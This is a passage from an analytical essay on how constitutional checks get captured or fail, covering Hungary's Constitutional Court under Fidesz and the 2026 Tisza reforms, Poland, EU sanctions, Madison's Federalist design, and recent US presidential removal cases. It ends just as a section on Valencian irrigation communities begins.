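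The government says it wanted to curb judicial overreach, reduce the backlog of cases and give parliament a role in appointing judges. In November 2026 the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation that promotes judicial independence, agreed that the Supreme Court had taken on some of parliament's work. But it concluded that the 26th and 27th Amendments had produced "systemic judicial capture", according to Pakistan Link's *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments* (2026). Express News (2026) reported in August that the Supreme Court had refused to accept a petition against the 27th Amendment. If the Federal Constitutional Court ever hears such a case, its judges will have to rule on the law that created their jobs.

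## Hungary's Constitutional Court under a governing supermajority

A constitutional court has no soldiers, so it can't seize power as an army can, but it is vulnerable because politicians choose its judges, write its rules and decide whether to obey it. Hungary set up an unusually powerful constitutional court at the end of communism. Starting in 2010, a party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament took control of it in about three years.

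### Why states created constitutional courts

Ordinary judges apply the laws that parliament passes. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen did not trust a parliament to judge its own work, so he wanted a separate court to decide whether those laws respected the constitution. Austria adopted his design in 1920. In 1931 the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that the head of state should guard the constitution instead, since a court with such power would become a political body. Kelsen answered that a constitution has to restrain the head of state too. By then he had lost his seat on the Austrian court, after parliament amended the constitution to end all the judges' terms.

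Hungary's Communist officials and the opposition agreed to create a constitutional court during talks in 1989. According to *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018), they wanted it to counterbalance the executive even before the first free elections. The court opened in January 1990 and soon abolished the death penalty. Anyone could ask it to review a law, even one that didn't affect them.

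A committee with a member from every party in parliament nominated the court's 11 judges, and each nominee then needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament. Parties usually had to compromise, as Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) explains. They could check each other this way only as long as no party won two-thirds of the seats alone.

The court had critics well before 2010. *The Hungarian Constitutional Court's Place in the Constitutional System of Hungary* summarises the views of those who thought it too activist and wanted elected politicians to have more say. In 1995, for example, the judges struck down parts of an austerity programme. The critics' view is a reasonable argument for narrowing a court's powers, but not for letting one party choose all its judges.

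### How Fidesz took control of the court

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. This let them elect judges and amend the constitution without anyone else's consent, which left no legal authority above the party's leadership.

According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2015), a human rights organisation, Fidesz changed the rule for nominating Constitutional Court judges in June 2010. Parties now had seats on the nominating committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, so Fidesz controlled it. In July parliament elected István Stumpf to the court. He had run the Prime Minister's Office in Orbán's first government, according to the court's *Former members of the Constitutional Court*.

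The older judges still had a majority. In October 2010 the court struck down a 98% tax on large severance payments because it applied to money people had already received. Within weeks parliament took away most of the court's power over budget and tax laws, which the judges could now annul only for violating a few listed rights. Windisch (2026), in *Oda a Fidesz bosszúja*, describes this step as Fidesz's revenge. Parliament also passed the tax again and backdated it to 2005. In May 2011 the court annulled most of the retroactive part for violating human dignity, one of the listed rights.

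Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and five new judges took their seats in September 2011. After two more appointments in the spring of 2013, Fidesz had chosen eight of the 15 judges, a bare majority. Without the four extra seats, it would have chosen only four of 11.

Fidesz also wrote a new constitution, in force from January 2012, which lengthened the judges' terms from nine years to 12. It ended the public's right to challenge any law, so challenges had to come mainly from the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament. The divided opposition struggled to gather that many signatures.

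Parliament also lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. The EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful in November 2012, but by then the authorities had already filled many of the vacancies. A single official replaced a judicial council in administering the courts, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary Fact Sheets* (2014). In 2013 Fidesz abolished the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which let five judges it favoured stay in office, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

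### The Fourth Amendment

In December 2012, the older judges still had a majority and made a last attempt to restrain the government. Parliament had passed a set of "transitional provisions" separately from the new constitution and declared them part of it. The court could not review the constitution's content, but it ruled that parliament's declaration was not enough to make the provisions part of the constitution, and it annulled many of them.

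Fidesz responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which moved much of the annulled material into the constitution itself. It also allowed the court to review amendments only for mistakes in how parliament passed them. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American legal scholar, told the US Helsinki Commission a week later that the government had amended its new constitution four times in 15 months, using only its own bloc's votes and rejecting every opposition proposal.

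The Fourth Amendment came before the court in May, when Fidesz's appointees held eight seats. The court applied the new limit on review to the amendment that had introduced it, so it declined to examine the amendment's content. In Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi recalls that one dissenter, András Bragyova, argued that the judges should have tested the amendment against the unamended constitution, which contained no such limit.

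### The prosecutor's office

A court can act on corruption only if a prosecutor brings a case. In December 2010 parliament elected Péter Polt as chief prosecutor, a post he had held under Orbán's first government. His new term was nine years instead of six, and he could stay on after it if two-thirds of parliament did not agree on a successor. A later government with an ordinary majority would therefore have had to keep him.

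Parliament re-elected Polt as chief prosecutor in 2019 for a term running to 2028. In December 2024 it removed the requirement that the chief prosecutor come from within the prosecution service (ConstitutionNet, *Hungary's parliament adopts constitutional amendment revising requirements for chief prosecutor and judges*, 2024). Farkas warned in *Hungary's 14th Constitutional Amendment* (2025) that this opened the post to political appointees. Polt left the post in 2025 to become president of the Constitutional Court. At both institutions, Fidesz had used a two-thirds vote that it controlled and a term long enough to outlast an election defeat.

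### How the rulings changed

Three Hungarian human rights organisations studied 23 prominent cases to see whether Fidesz's appointees changed how the court ruled. In all ten cases decided before those appointees had a majority, the court ruled against the government's interests. In the 13 decided afterwards, it ruled for the government ten times, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee reports. If those ten wins had been distributed at random among the 23 cases, the chance that none would be in the first ten cases would be about one in 4,000.

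Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the study has other weaknesses. The organisations chose the cases themselves and were critics of the government. The constitution also changed between the two groups of cases, so even the old judges might have decided some of the later ones differently. Evidence on individual judges helps with that problem. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's Government Has Taken Control of the Constitutional Court* reports that Egon Dienes-Oehm, Béla Pokol and Mária Szívós almost always sided with the government even before the new judges had a majority, so they were disagreeing with colleagues applying the same law.

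*Political positions and networks of judges* (2018) maps which judges joined one another in dissent. It finds political blocs on the court already in the period from 1999 to 2010, so Fidesz did not bring politics to a neutral court. The judges of 2010 to 2015 were less polarised, though a division between old and new judges also appeared. But the article does not measure how often the government won, and the government could win more often even if the judges disagreed less.

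Scheppele calls this method autocratic legalism. In her 2018 article of that title, she describes elected leaders who use their mandate to lawfully remove the checks on their power. Such leaders are hard to catch because each step may look ordinary. For example, Italy's constitutional court also has 15 judges, and many countries retire people at 62. Someone who compares the rules one at a time with those of other democracies can miss that the same party gains from every change.

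In *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), Rosalind Dixon and David Landau examine what leaders can do with a court once they control it. They distinguish a weak form of abuse, in which judges uphold measures that damage democracy, from a strong form, in which judges do the damage themselves, for instance by removing a limit that the leader lacks the votes to repeal. The Hungarian ruling of May 2013 fits the weak form, and a 2016 ruling comes closer to the strong one. Fidesz had temporarily lost its two-thirds majority and fell two votes short of amending the constitution to defend Hungary's "constitutional identity" against EU law. A few weeks later, the court developed such a doctrine itself.

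### The European Union as a higher custodian

When every guardian inside a country answers to one party, the hierarchical solution is to appeal to an authority outside the country. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets member states suspend some of a government's rights, including its vote, for violating the Union's values. The accused government has no vote in the process, so 26 of the present 27 member states can vote.

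| Finding or penalty | Who decides | Agreement needed among the other 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | Ministers | 21 governments |
| Serious and persistent breach | Heads of state or government | All 26 |
| Suspension of rights | Ministers | 72% of the governments, representing 65% of the population |

The European Parliament must also consent to the first two. Suspension requires a finding of a serious and persistent breach, so one friendly government can prevent it.

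The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, after the governing Law and Justice party took over the country's constitutional tribunal. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Orbán had promised in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland, and Poland's government made Hungary the same promise. Some lawyers suggested pursuing both cases together so that neither government could vote to save the other, but the member states never tried it.

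The two governments were in the position of Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors after years of working together. Neither gained anything by exposing the other, and each expected to need protection later. When Poland changed government in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Orbán similar support. EU ministers held repeated hearings on Hungary during Orbán's rule but never voted even on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values.

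Withholding money worked better, because a single ally could not block it. A 2020 regulation allows ministers to suspend EU funds by a qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law endanger the budget. They froze 6.3 billion euros for Hungary in December 2022, and the Commission held back larger sums under other rules. In 2023 Hungary gave its judges' council more power and stopped public authorities from taking final court judgments to the Constitutional Court.

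In December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros to Hungary, on the eve of a summit where Orbán could block accession talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary's judicial reforms justified the payment, and the European Parliament sued to annul it. Whatever its reason for paying, the Commission was supervising a government whose cooperation it needed on Ukraine. The pressure led to changes in the ordinary courts, but Fidesz's appointees remained in charge of the Constitutional Court and the prosecutor's office.

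### What the election of April 2026 changed

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Fidesz lost despite its capture of institutions, and the large bonus that its electoral system gives the winner went to Tisza. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) notes that Tisza turned 54% of the vote into about 70% of the seats, almost exactly what Fidesz had done in 2022.

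Magyar gave Fidesz's appointees until the end of May to resign, and none did. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which keeps Orbán from returning to the post. On 13 July it passed the 17th Amendment. Its provisions include the immediate removal of President Tamás Sulyok and a 12-year limit on service in parliament (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). The amendment also restored the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges.

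President Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024, had tried to stop the amendment that ended his term. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could end officials' terms by amending the constitution. Seven judges withdrew because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda. When Sulyok signed the amendment in July, he complained that his office no longer served as a check on anyone, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026).

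Opponents then challenged the amendment in court, which rejected their petitions in August. The majority relied on the Fourth Amendment, under which the court may review constitutional amendments only for procedure. Fidesz had written that rule to protect itself, but it now benefited Tisza. Polt dissented, arguing that the court should consider the measure's substance and not just its label as a "constitutional amendment", as the older judges had done against Fidesz in 2012. Drinóczi observes that several judges in the majority also disliked the changes but said they lacked the power to stop them.

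The age limit removed Polt and three other judges in September, and the limit on parliamentary service had already removed a fifth judge. Parliament filled those seats and one more that fell vacant in November. Nine of the 15 judges still remain from the Fidesz years, although LMP, a small opposition party, supported four of them in 2016. Those four judges' terms end in 2028. In November the judges elected Pál Sonnevend, one of the new members, as their president (infoGyőr, *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke*, 2026).

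At Hungary's other oversight bodies, the chief prosecutor resigned in July and the head of the media authority was dismissed, but the heads of the supreme court and the audit office were still in place in mid-September, according to Népszava's *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá* (2026).

### The dilemma of restoration

Leaving captured guardians in office lets a defeated party keep part of its power, but removing them early gives every later majority a precedent for removing guardians it dislikes.

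Defenders of the removals point out that the ordinary procedure depended on the captured institution. Impeaching President Sulyok would have meant a trial before the Constitutional Court, most of whose judges, like him, owed their seats to Fidesz. In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski adds that Sulyok could hardly claim to be a neutral guardian. In 2025 he signed without comment an amendment that helped Fidesz ban Budapest Pride, and he sought the court's help only when his own job was at risk. Tisza's majority elected Chronowski to the court two months after the article appeared, which gave her a stake in the dispute.

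Security of tenure is valuable because it protects officials who restrain the government. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, argue in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that a government may override it when officials have helped to dismantle the rule of law, provided that the government explains the need, consults widely and lets an independent procedure choose the successors. They would have removed every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement. This criterion would have removed more judges than Tisza's, but it is tied to the original abuse rather than to the judges' age.

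The critics' best evidence is that some of the government's steps closely resemble those of Fidesz. In 2012 Fidesz used the new constitution to cut short the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticised its judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Hungary. Human Rights Watch likens the new age limit to Fidesz's forced retirement of judges in 2011. The comparison is only partly fair because, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee points out, the limit of 70 dates from the democratic transition and Fidesz had abolished it. The government's haste is harder to excuse, since it allowed five days for public comment on the 17th Amendment, while Hungarian law requires at least eight even for an ordinary bill, according to the committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026).

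Frozen EU funds may have added to the hurry. Some were close to expiring (Jaraczewski, 2026, *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*), and the government wanted reforms in place to release them.

A new majority's intentions are hard to verify, but observers can check whether each change increases or reduces its power over the institutions that oversee it.

| Rule or change in 2026 | Effect on the governing party's power |
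|---|---|
| Court regains full review of tax and budget laws | Reduces it |
| Judges, not parliament, elect the court's president | Reduces it |
| Judges shortlist candidates to head the supreme court | Reduces it |
| Parliament removes the president by a one-off clause | Increases it |
| Nobody may stand again after 12 years in parliament | Bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members |
| Fidesz's rule for nominating constitutional judges stays | Preserves it |

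Fidesz never gave up power in the ways the first three rows describe, so the two governments are not equivalent. The last row is the hardest to defend. Removing a president may require an exceptional act, but nothing about the emergency required Tisza to choose new judges alone. Népszava reports that few commentators doubted the ability or independence of its nominees, but relying on the nominees' character leaves the next supermajority free to choose worse judges.

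Tisza left one removal, that of the supreme court's president, to the judges. Fidesz had appointed him over the judiciary's opposition, and the 17th Amendment lets judges start proceedings to recall him. The details are unsettled, but politicians have suggested that recall will need two-thirds of the judges who vote. If 60% voted against him, he would stay in office without the confidence of most of his colleagues. Fazekas and colleagues think this could deepen the crisis in the courts.

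Fidesz has sent its own objections to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The commission is due to consider its opinion on 11 and 12 December 2026, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026). Most of the removals it is assessing will have happened months earlier.

### Poland without a supermajority

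Poland's reformers faced the dilemma with far fewer votes. In 2015 Law and Justice had put three judges into seats on the constitutional tribunal that the previous parliament had lawfully filled, and in 2016 its government refused to publish rulings it disliked. Law and Justice lacked the votes to amend the constitution, as Fidesz had done, so it broke the existing rules instead. That gave its opponents a clearer legal reason than Fidesz's opponents had to reject some of the judges. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of the three was not a lawful tribunal.

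Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. It needed 276 to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice. When the coalition passed laws to reform the tribunal in 2024, Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review.

The government therefore looked for ways to act without new legislation. It replaced the managers of public broadcasters using the state's rights as a shareholder, and it declared the national prosecutor's 2022 appointment invalid from the start. After parliament passed a resolution in March 2024 questioning the tribunal's legitimacy, the government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, as Law and Justice had done. Supporters argued that publishing them would treat unlawful judges as lawful, but a government that decides which rulings count is no longer under the court's control, even if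 it is right about the judges.

The safest alternative was to wait and replace the tribunal's judges as their terms ended. The coalition could have done this because the lower house elects them by a simple majority for nine years. At first, though, it left vacancies unfilled to avoid lending the tribunal legitimacy, and Law and Justice's appointees kept control.

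## The United States Constitution: branches that check each other

The US Constitution divides power among several bodies and gives each a way to obstruct the others, whereas Hungary relied on one court to restrain parliament. James Madison explained the reasoning in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed constitution.

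### The custodian Madison rejected

Pennsylvania had already tried a special guardian. Its 1776 constitution required voters to elect a Council of Censors every seven years to investigate whether anyone had violated the constitution and whether the legislature and the executive had taken each other's powers. The censors could publicly criticise officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. Only one council ever met, in 1783 and 1784.

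In *The Federalist 50*, which Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison judged the council a failure. Its leading members also led the state's political parties, and many had held office during the years under review. Two had been vice-presidents of the state, two speakers of the assembly, and fourteen members of the assembly. They were therefore judging measures they had supported or opposed themselves.

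The censors split into two blocs, and the same men opposed each other in every vote, however unrelated the questions were. Madison took this as proof that they were voting out of passion, because people who reason freely about separate questions will not always divide the same way. He also doubted that the council had always read the constitution correctly. Its rulings changed nothing anyway, and he believed that in one dispute the legislature had rejected the council's reading and won.

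Madison thought a better timetable would not have helped. Censors reviewing recent events would share the passions those events had aroused, while the prospect of a review many years away would do little to restrain an assembly. He asked whether an assembly "eagerly bent on some favorite object" would stop because someone might censure it in ten or twenty years. By then the damage might be complete, or too deeply rooted to undo. He also thought barring recent officeholders from the council would not help, since their replacements would come from the same parties and probably be less able.

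He accepted that one experiment in unusual circumstances might not be conclusive, but he didn't accept Pennsylvania's bitter divisions as an excuse for the council. He argued that any free state would have parties, except when a general emergency united everyone. This is also a problem for the design he preferred, because parties can divide a Congress as easily as a council.

### Ambition against ambition

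Critics of the proposed constitution complained that it mixed powers that the French philosopher Montesquieu had wanted to keep separate. Madison replied in No. 47 that Montesquieu had objected only to one branch holding the whole power of another. Some mixing is necessary, because a branch with no share in the others' work cannot defend itself against them. In No. 48 he argued that written limits alone, which he called "parchment barriers", would not keep each branch within its powers. His evidence included the censors' report, which found that Pennsylvania's assembly had passed bills without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and decided cases that belonged to the judges.

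Madison set out his solution in Federalist No. 51, where he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch needs the means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to do so. An ambitious senator, for example, would want the Senate to be powerful and would resent a president who ignored it. Madison also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and pay. He made an exception for judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, because he expected lifetime tenure to end any feeling of dependence on the people who chose them.

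| Body | How its members get office | Main ways it can obstruct the others |
|---|---|---|
| President | Electors from each state, every four years | Vetoes bills, nominates judges |
| House of Representatives | Voters in districts, every two years | Refuses money, impeaches officials |
| Senate | State legislatures at first, voters since 1913; six-year terms | Rejects nominees, tries impeachments |
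| Federal courts | President nominates, Senate confirms; tenure for life | Refuse to apply unlawful acts |

The powers in the table form a circle, like Hurwicz's circle of guards, with no branch at the top. The president commands the army, but Congress funds it. Congress passes the laws, but judges can refuse to apply them, and the president and Senate choose the judges.

The design still depends on things that the Constitution cannot supply. Officials have to care about the power of their own branch, and Madison called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government". Hamilton conceded in Federalist No. 78 that judges command neither soldiers nor money and rely on the executive to carry out their rulings.

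### When both bodies must agree

Dividing power does not always protect the public. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, study politicians who can divert public money to themselves and voters who can punish them only at the next election. They find that separation helps voters when the executive and the legislature have opposed interests and must both agree to any policy.

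A made-up budget shows why. The government can raise up to 100 in tax, public services cost 20, and another term in office is worth 60 to a sole ruler. The ruler could steal all 100 and lose the election. Voters therefore have to tolerate the theft of 40, which, added to the 60 from another term, matches what the ruler would get by stealing everything. If they tolerate less, the ruler will steal all 100.

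If the office is now divided between a president and a legislature, each of whom values another term at 30 and can spend without the other's consent, voters have to tolerate theft of 35 by each. This is because either could take the 65 that the other leaves, which is worth exactly as much as 35 and another term. Total theft rises from 40 to 70, because each body can still empty the treasury but has only half as much to lose. Economists call this a common-pool problem, and Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn in the working-paper version (1997) that it can make separation of powers harmful.

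Suppose instead that the president sets the tax and the legislature decides how to spend it. The president has no reason to collect more than 20, because the legislature would decide who got the rest. The legislature could steal the 20, but it would then lose a term worth 30, so neither branch steals anything.

| Arrangement | Theft that voters must tolerate |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 40 |
| Two bodies that can each spend alone | 70 |
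| President sets the tax, legislature sets the spending | 0 |
| The same two bodies, sharing what they steal | 40 |

The result no longer holds in the bottom row, where the president and the legislature trust each other to share the money. They are then in the same position as a single ruler, and dividing power between them protects nobody. If voters also rely on each of them to expose what the other is hiding, they are even worse guards than the figures suggest.

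### What citizens have to agree on

Elections discipline officials only while officials respect the results. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that rulers respect limits when it is in their own interest, because they expect citizens to resist together if they don't. Citizens have difficulty coordinating that resistance.

Suppose a ruler can take 3 units from either the farmers or the merchants. Each group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join. When the ruler robs the farmers, the merchants save 1 unit by staying out, and the farmers give in because they cannot win alone. The merchants have a reason to help only if they consider later years. If abandoning the farmers means the ruler will rob the merchants every other year, the merchants save 1 unit once but lose an average of 1.5 units a year.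 A ruler who expects them to see this will leave both groups alone, so neither has to resist.

Such a pact is fragile. The ruler can buy off the merchants with part of what he takes from the farmers. The groups may also disagree about what counts as robbery. If the farmers call a new tax theft and the merchants think it lawful, the merchants won't help resist it, and the farmers will conclude that the pact is over. A constitution helps by stating in advance what the ruler may not do, which gives the groups a focal point in Schelling's sense.

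Weingast applies the argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings could mistreat their Whig opponents while the Tories supported the Crown. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined to remove him. The settlement that followed listed the royal abuses that neither party would accept. In the later *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) treat this shared standard of what deserves punishment as a requirement of any legal order that ordinary people enforce. A court can supply the standard without commanding soldiers, but only if people on both sides accept its rulings.

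### Parties that span the branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made the main objection to Madison's design. They argue that a politician's career depends more on the party than on the branch, so members of Congress help a president of their own party and resist one from the other. When one party holds all the branches, they cooperate instead of competing. According to *Legal Paper Makes Waves* in The Law School Magazine, a single party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

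Levinson and Pildes do not expect courts to check the president when Congress does not. Judges usually uphold a president's action if Congress has authorised or silently accepted it, and a Congress of the president's party does one or the other. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court found that a resolution Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks was enough to justify military detention. Strong judicial review may therefore be available "only when least necessary". One remedy they propose is to give the minority party some investigative powers, such as the power to demand documents and testimony.

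The law professor Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought parts of it were overstated. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, with little success, to defend the Senate's powers against a Republican president. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) treats partisan loyalty as a breakdown of the system, because members of Congress ought to protect their institution whoever is president. That may be right as a standard of conduct, but Pildes answers that telling legislators to be more responsible won't work while their incentives stay the same.

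Elinson argues in *The Merits of Faction* that divisions inside parties matter more than whether one party controls every branch. A divided majority may refuse to pass its own president's programme, and a divided opposition may fail to restrain a president it dislikes. In 2017, for instance, Republicans held the presidency and both houses, but three Republican senators were enough to defeat the repeal of President Obama's health law.

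Divisions within the president's party protect much better against new laws than against a president who acts without one. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats in 2025. Where a bill needed only a simple majority, four Republicans could defeat it by voting with the other side. To overturn a president's action, Congress would usually have to pass a law and then override his veto by two-thirds, which would take 20 Republican senators and many House Republicans. Removing him by impeachment would also take 20 Republican senators. The branches' checks on each other are therefore weak wherever a president can act first and leave the other branches to reverse it.

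### The costs of mutual checks

A system that requires several bodies to agree can also deadlock. In the autumn of 2025, Congress did not pass a spending law in time, and much of the federal government closed for 43 days. This kind of deadlock leaves existing policy in place, which is harmless if the policy is good but does harm when a new danger needs a response.

Checks can also make officials easier to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) tries to explain why Latin American voters approved new constitutions that strengthened their presidents, by 72% in Venezuela, 64% in Ecuador and 61% in Bolivia. In the model, a president from the poor majority wants to tax the rich for its benefit and also to enrich himself. Without checks he can do both, so a rich elite has little to offer him. Checks leave him with almost nothing to gain from office,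 which makes a bribe worth more to him. If the value of money to him grows with its square root, a bribe of 9 is worth 3 if he has nothing else, but only about 0.7 if he has already taken 40. Poor voters may therefore prefer a president who steals but taxes the rich for their benefit to one who seems honest but whom the elite can bribe. The model concerns countries with weak institutions, where such bribery is likely, and the Latin American presidents did not describe their reforms in those terms.

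Jacob Gersen and Matthew Stephenson argue in *Over-Accountability* (2014) that accountability can worsen the conduct of well-meaning officials, who may choose what looks right to badly informed voters over what they know to be right. Suppose a president knows that an unpopular rescue of the banks would benefit the country, and values that benefit at 10. She values another term at 50, and the rescue would cut her chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 15. She therefore lets the banks fail, but would rescue them if she could not stand again. This is an argument for protecting some officials from dismissal, provided that they have good intentions and know more than the people judging them.

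### The dismissal of the inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. These officials investigate fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The president may remove them, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. The notice gives Congress time to object before an investigation loses its leader.

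Trump fired the inspectors without giving notice or reasons. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, joined its senior Democrat in asking for an explanation, but Congress did not make Trump reinstate the inspectors, and eight of them sued.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, as Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025) reports, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports her reasoning that losing 30 days of work was not the irreparable harm required for such an order. If they had returned, Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

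The judge did not order the inspectors reinstated, so nobody disobeyed a court. The safeguard had already failed, because notice to Congress is useful only if Congress is willing to act on it, and a majority from the president's own party had little reason to.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of independent commissions seemed better protected. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, usually has three commissioners from the president's party and two from the other, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Since 1914, the law had allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democrats. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that one of them, Rebecca Slaughter,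 was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

The law supported her when she sued, because a unanimous Supreme Court had upheld the same protection in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about another FTC commissioner. A district judge ordered her reinstatement, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order because that precedent settled the matter. At the administration's request, the Supreme Court then suspended the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts. The administration had little reason to defy the lower courts openly, because a few months earlier the Supreme Court had let a similar dismissal at the labour relations board stand, which suggested that Trump would win.

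On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues in the government's name, all of which the majority counted as executive power. The majority also relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and on rulings since 2010 that had narrowed the precedent.

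Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal, that its framers did not debate the subject at their convention, and that independent agencies date back to 1887. She expected "chaos" over officials whose status the majority had left undecided. One such dispute, over immigration judges, was already under way. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that in March the board that hears dismissed federal workers' complaints accepted the administration's argument that the attorney general can fire these judges without restriction. The board's own members also risk dismissal, since an appeals court upheld Trump's removal of one of them in December 2025.

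Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed the three dissenters. This fits Levinson and Pildes's prediction that a court will not restrain a president when his party controls Congress. But the doctrine had been developing for years under presidents of both parties, and future Democratic presidents will benefit from it too. Sincere beliefs about presidential power explain the votes at least as well as loyalty to Trump.

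The decision replaces part of the system of mutual checks with a chain of command. Commissioners now answer to the president and, in Roberts's words, "the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The democratic argument for this is that voters cannot remove a commissioner who misuses power but can remove a president who tolerates it. However, they must judge everything a president does with a single vote, and a president in his second term cannot run again.

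### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 he had announced her dismissal over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denied making. The Court upheld the law that protects governors from dismissal without cause, citing the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". It also found that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Roberts wrote both opinions. The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should have this protection.

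Cook's case shows how a court without soldiers can get its orders followed. In September 2025 a district judge ordered that she could stay, and she kept attending meetings and voting on interest rates while the case continued. The Federal Reserve, whose staff had to carry out the order, had said it would follow any court decision. The administration appealed rather than trying to remove her by force.

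The other governors probably had reasons beyond respect for the law. If Trump could remove Cook on an untested accusation, he could remove them too. Myerson's captains object for the same reason when a ruler cheats one of them. The Federal Reserve also pays its staff from its own income, so neither Trump nor Congress could quickly punish it by withholding money. Slaughter's colleagues were in a weaker position, because Trump had already dismissed the only other Democrat.

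Cook's victory counts against the strongest version of Levinson and Pildes's claim, since one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time. But the victory was narrow, because on the Court's reasoning a president could still dismiss a governor for a good enough cause after hearing her defence.

### What Congress could still do

Congress can no longer protect most commissioners' jobs, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still change how commissions act. It could take back powers it has given them, require more than a simple majority for decisions, or set a quorum, the number of members who must be present. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees.

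A quorum could deter the president from dismissing commissioners. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, so a quorum of four would stop the commission from acting without someone from outside the president's party. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But he could try to nominate an independent who agreed with him, and the opposition members could block the commission's work by staying away.

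Such a rule would first have to become law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in Slaughter's case, expects presidents to veto any attempt to reduce the regulatory power they now control. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to recover power it once gave away by a simple majority.

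## Irrigation communities in Valencia: monitoring without a supreme authority

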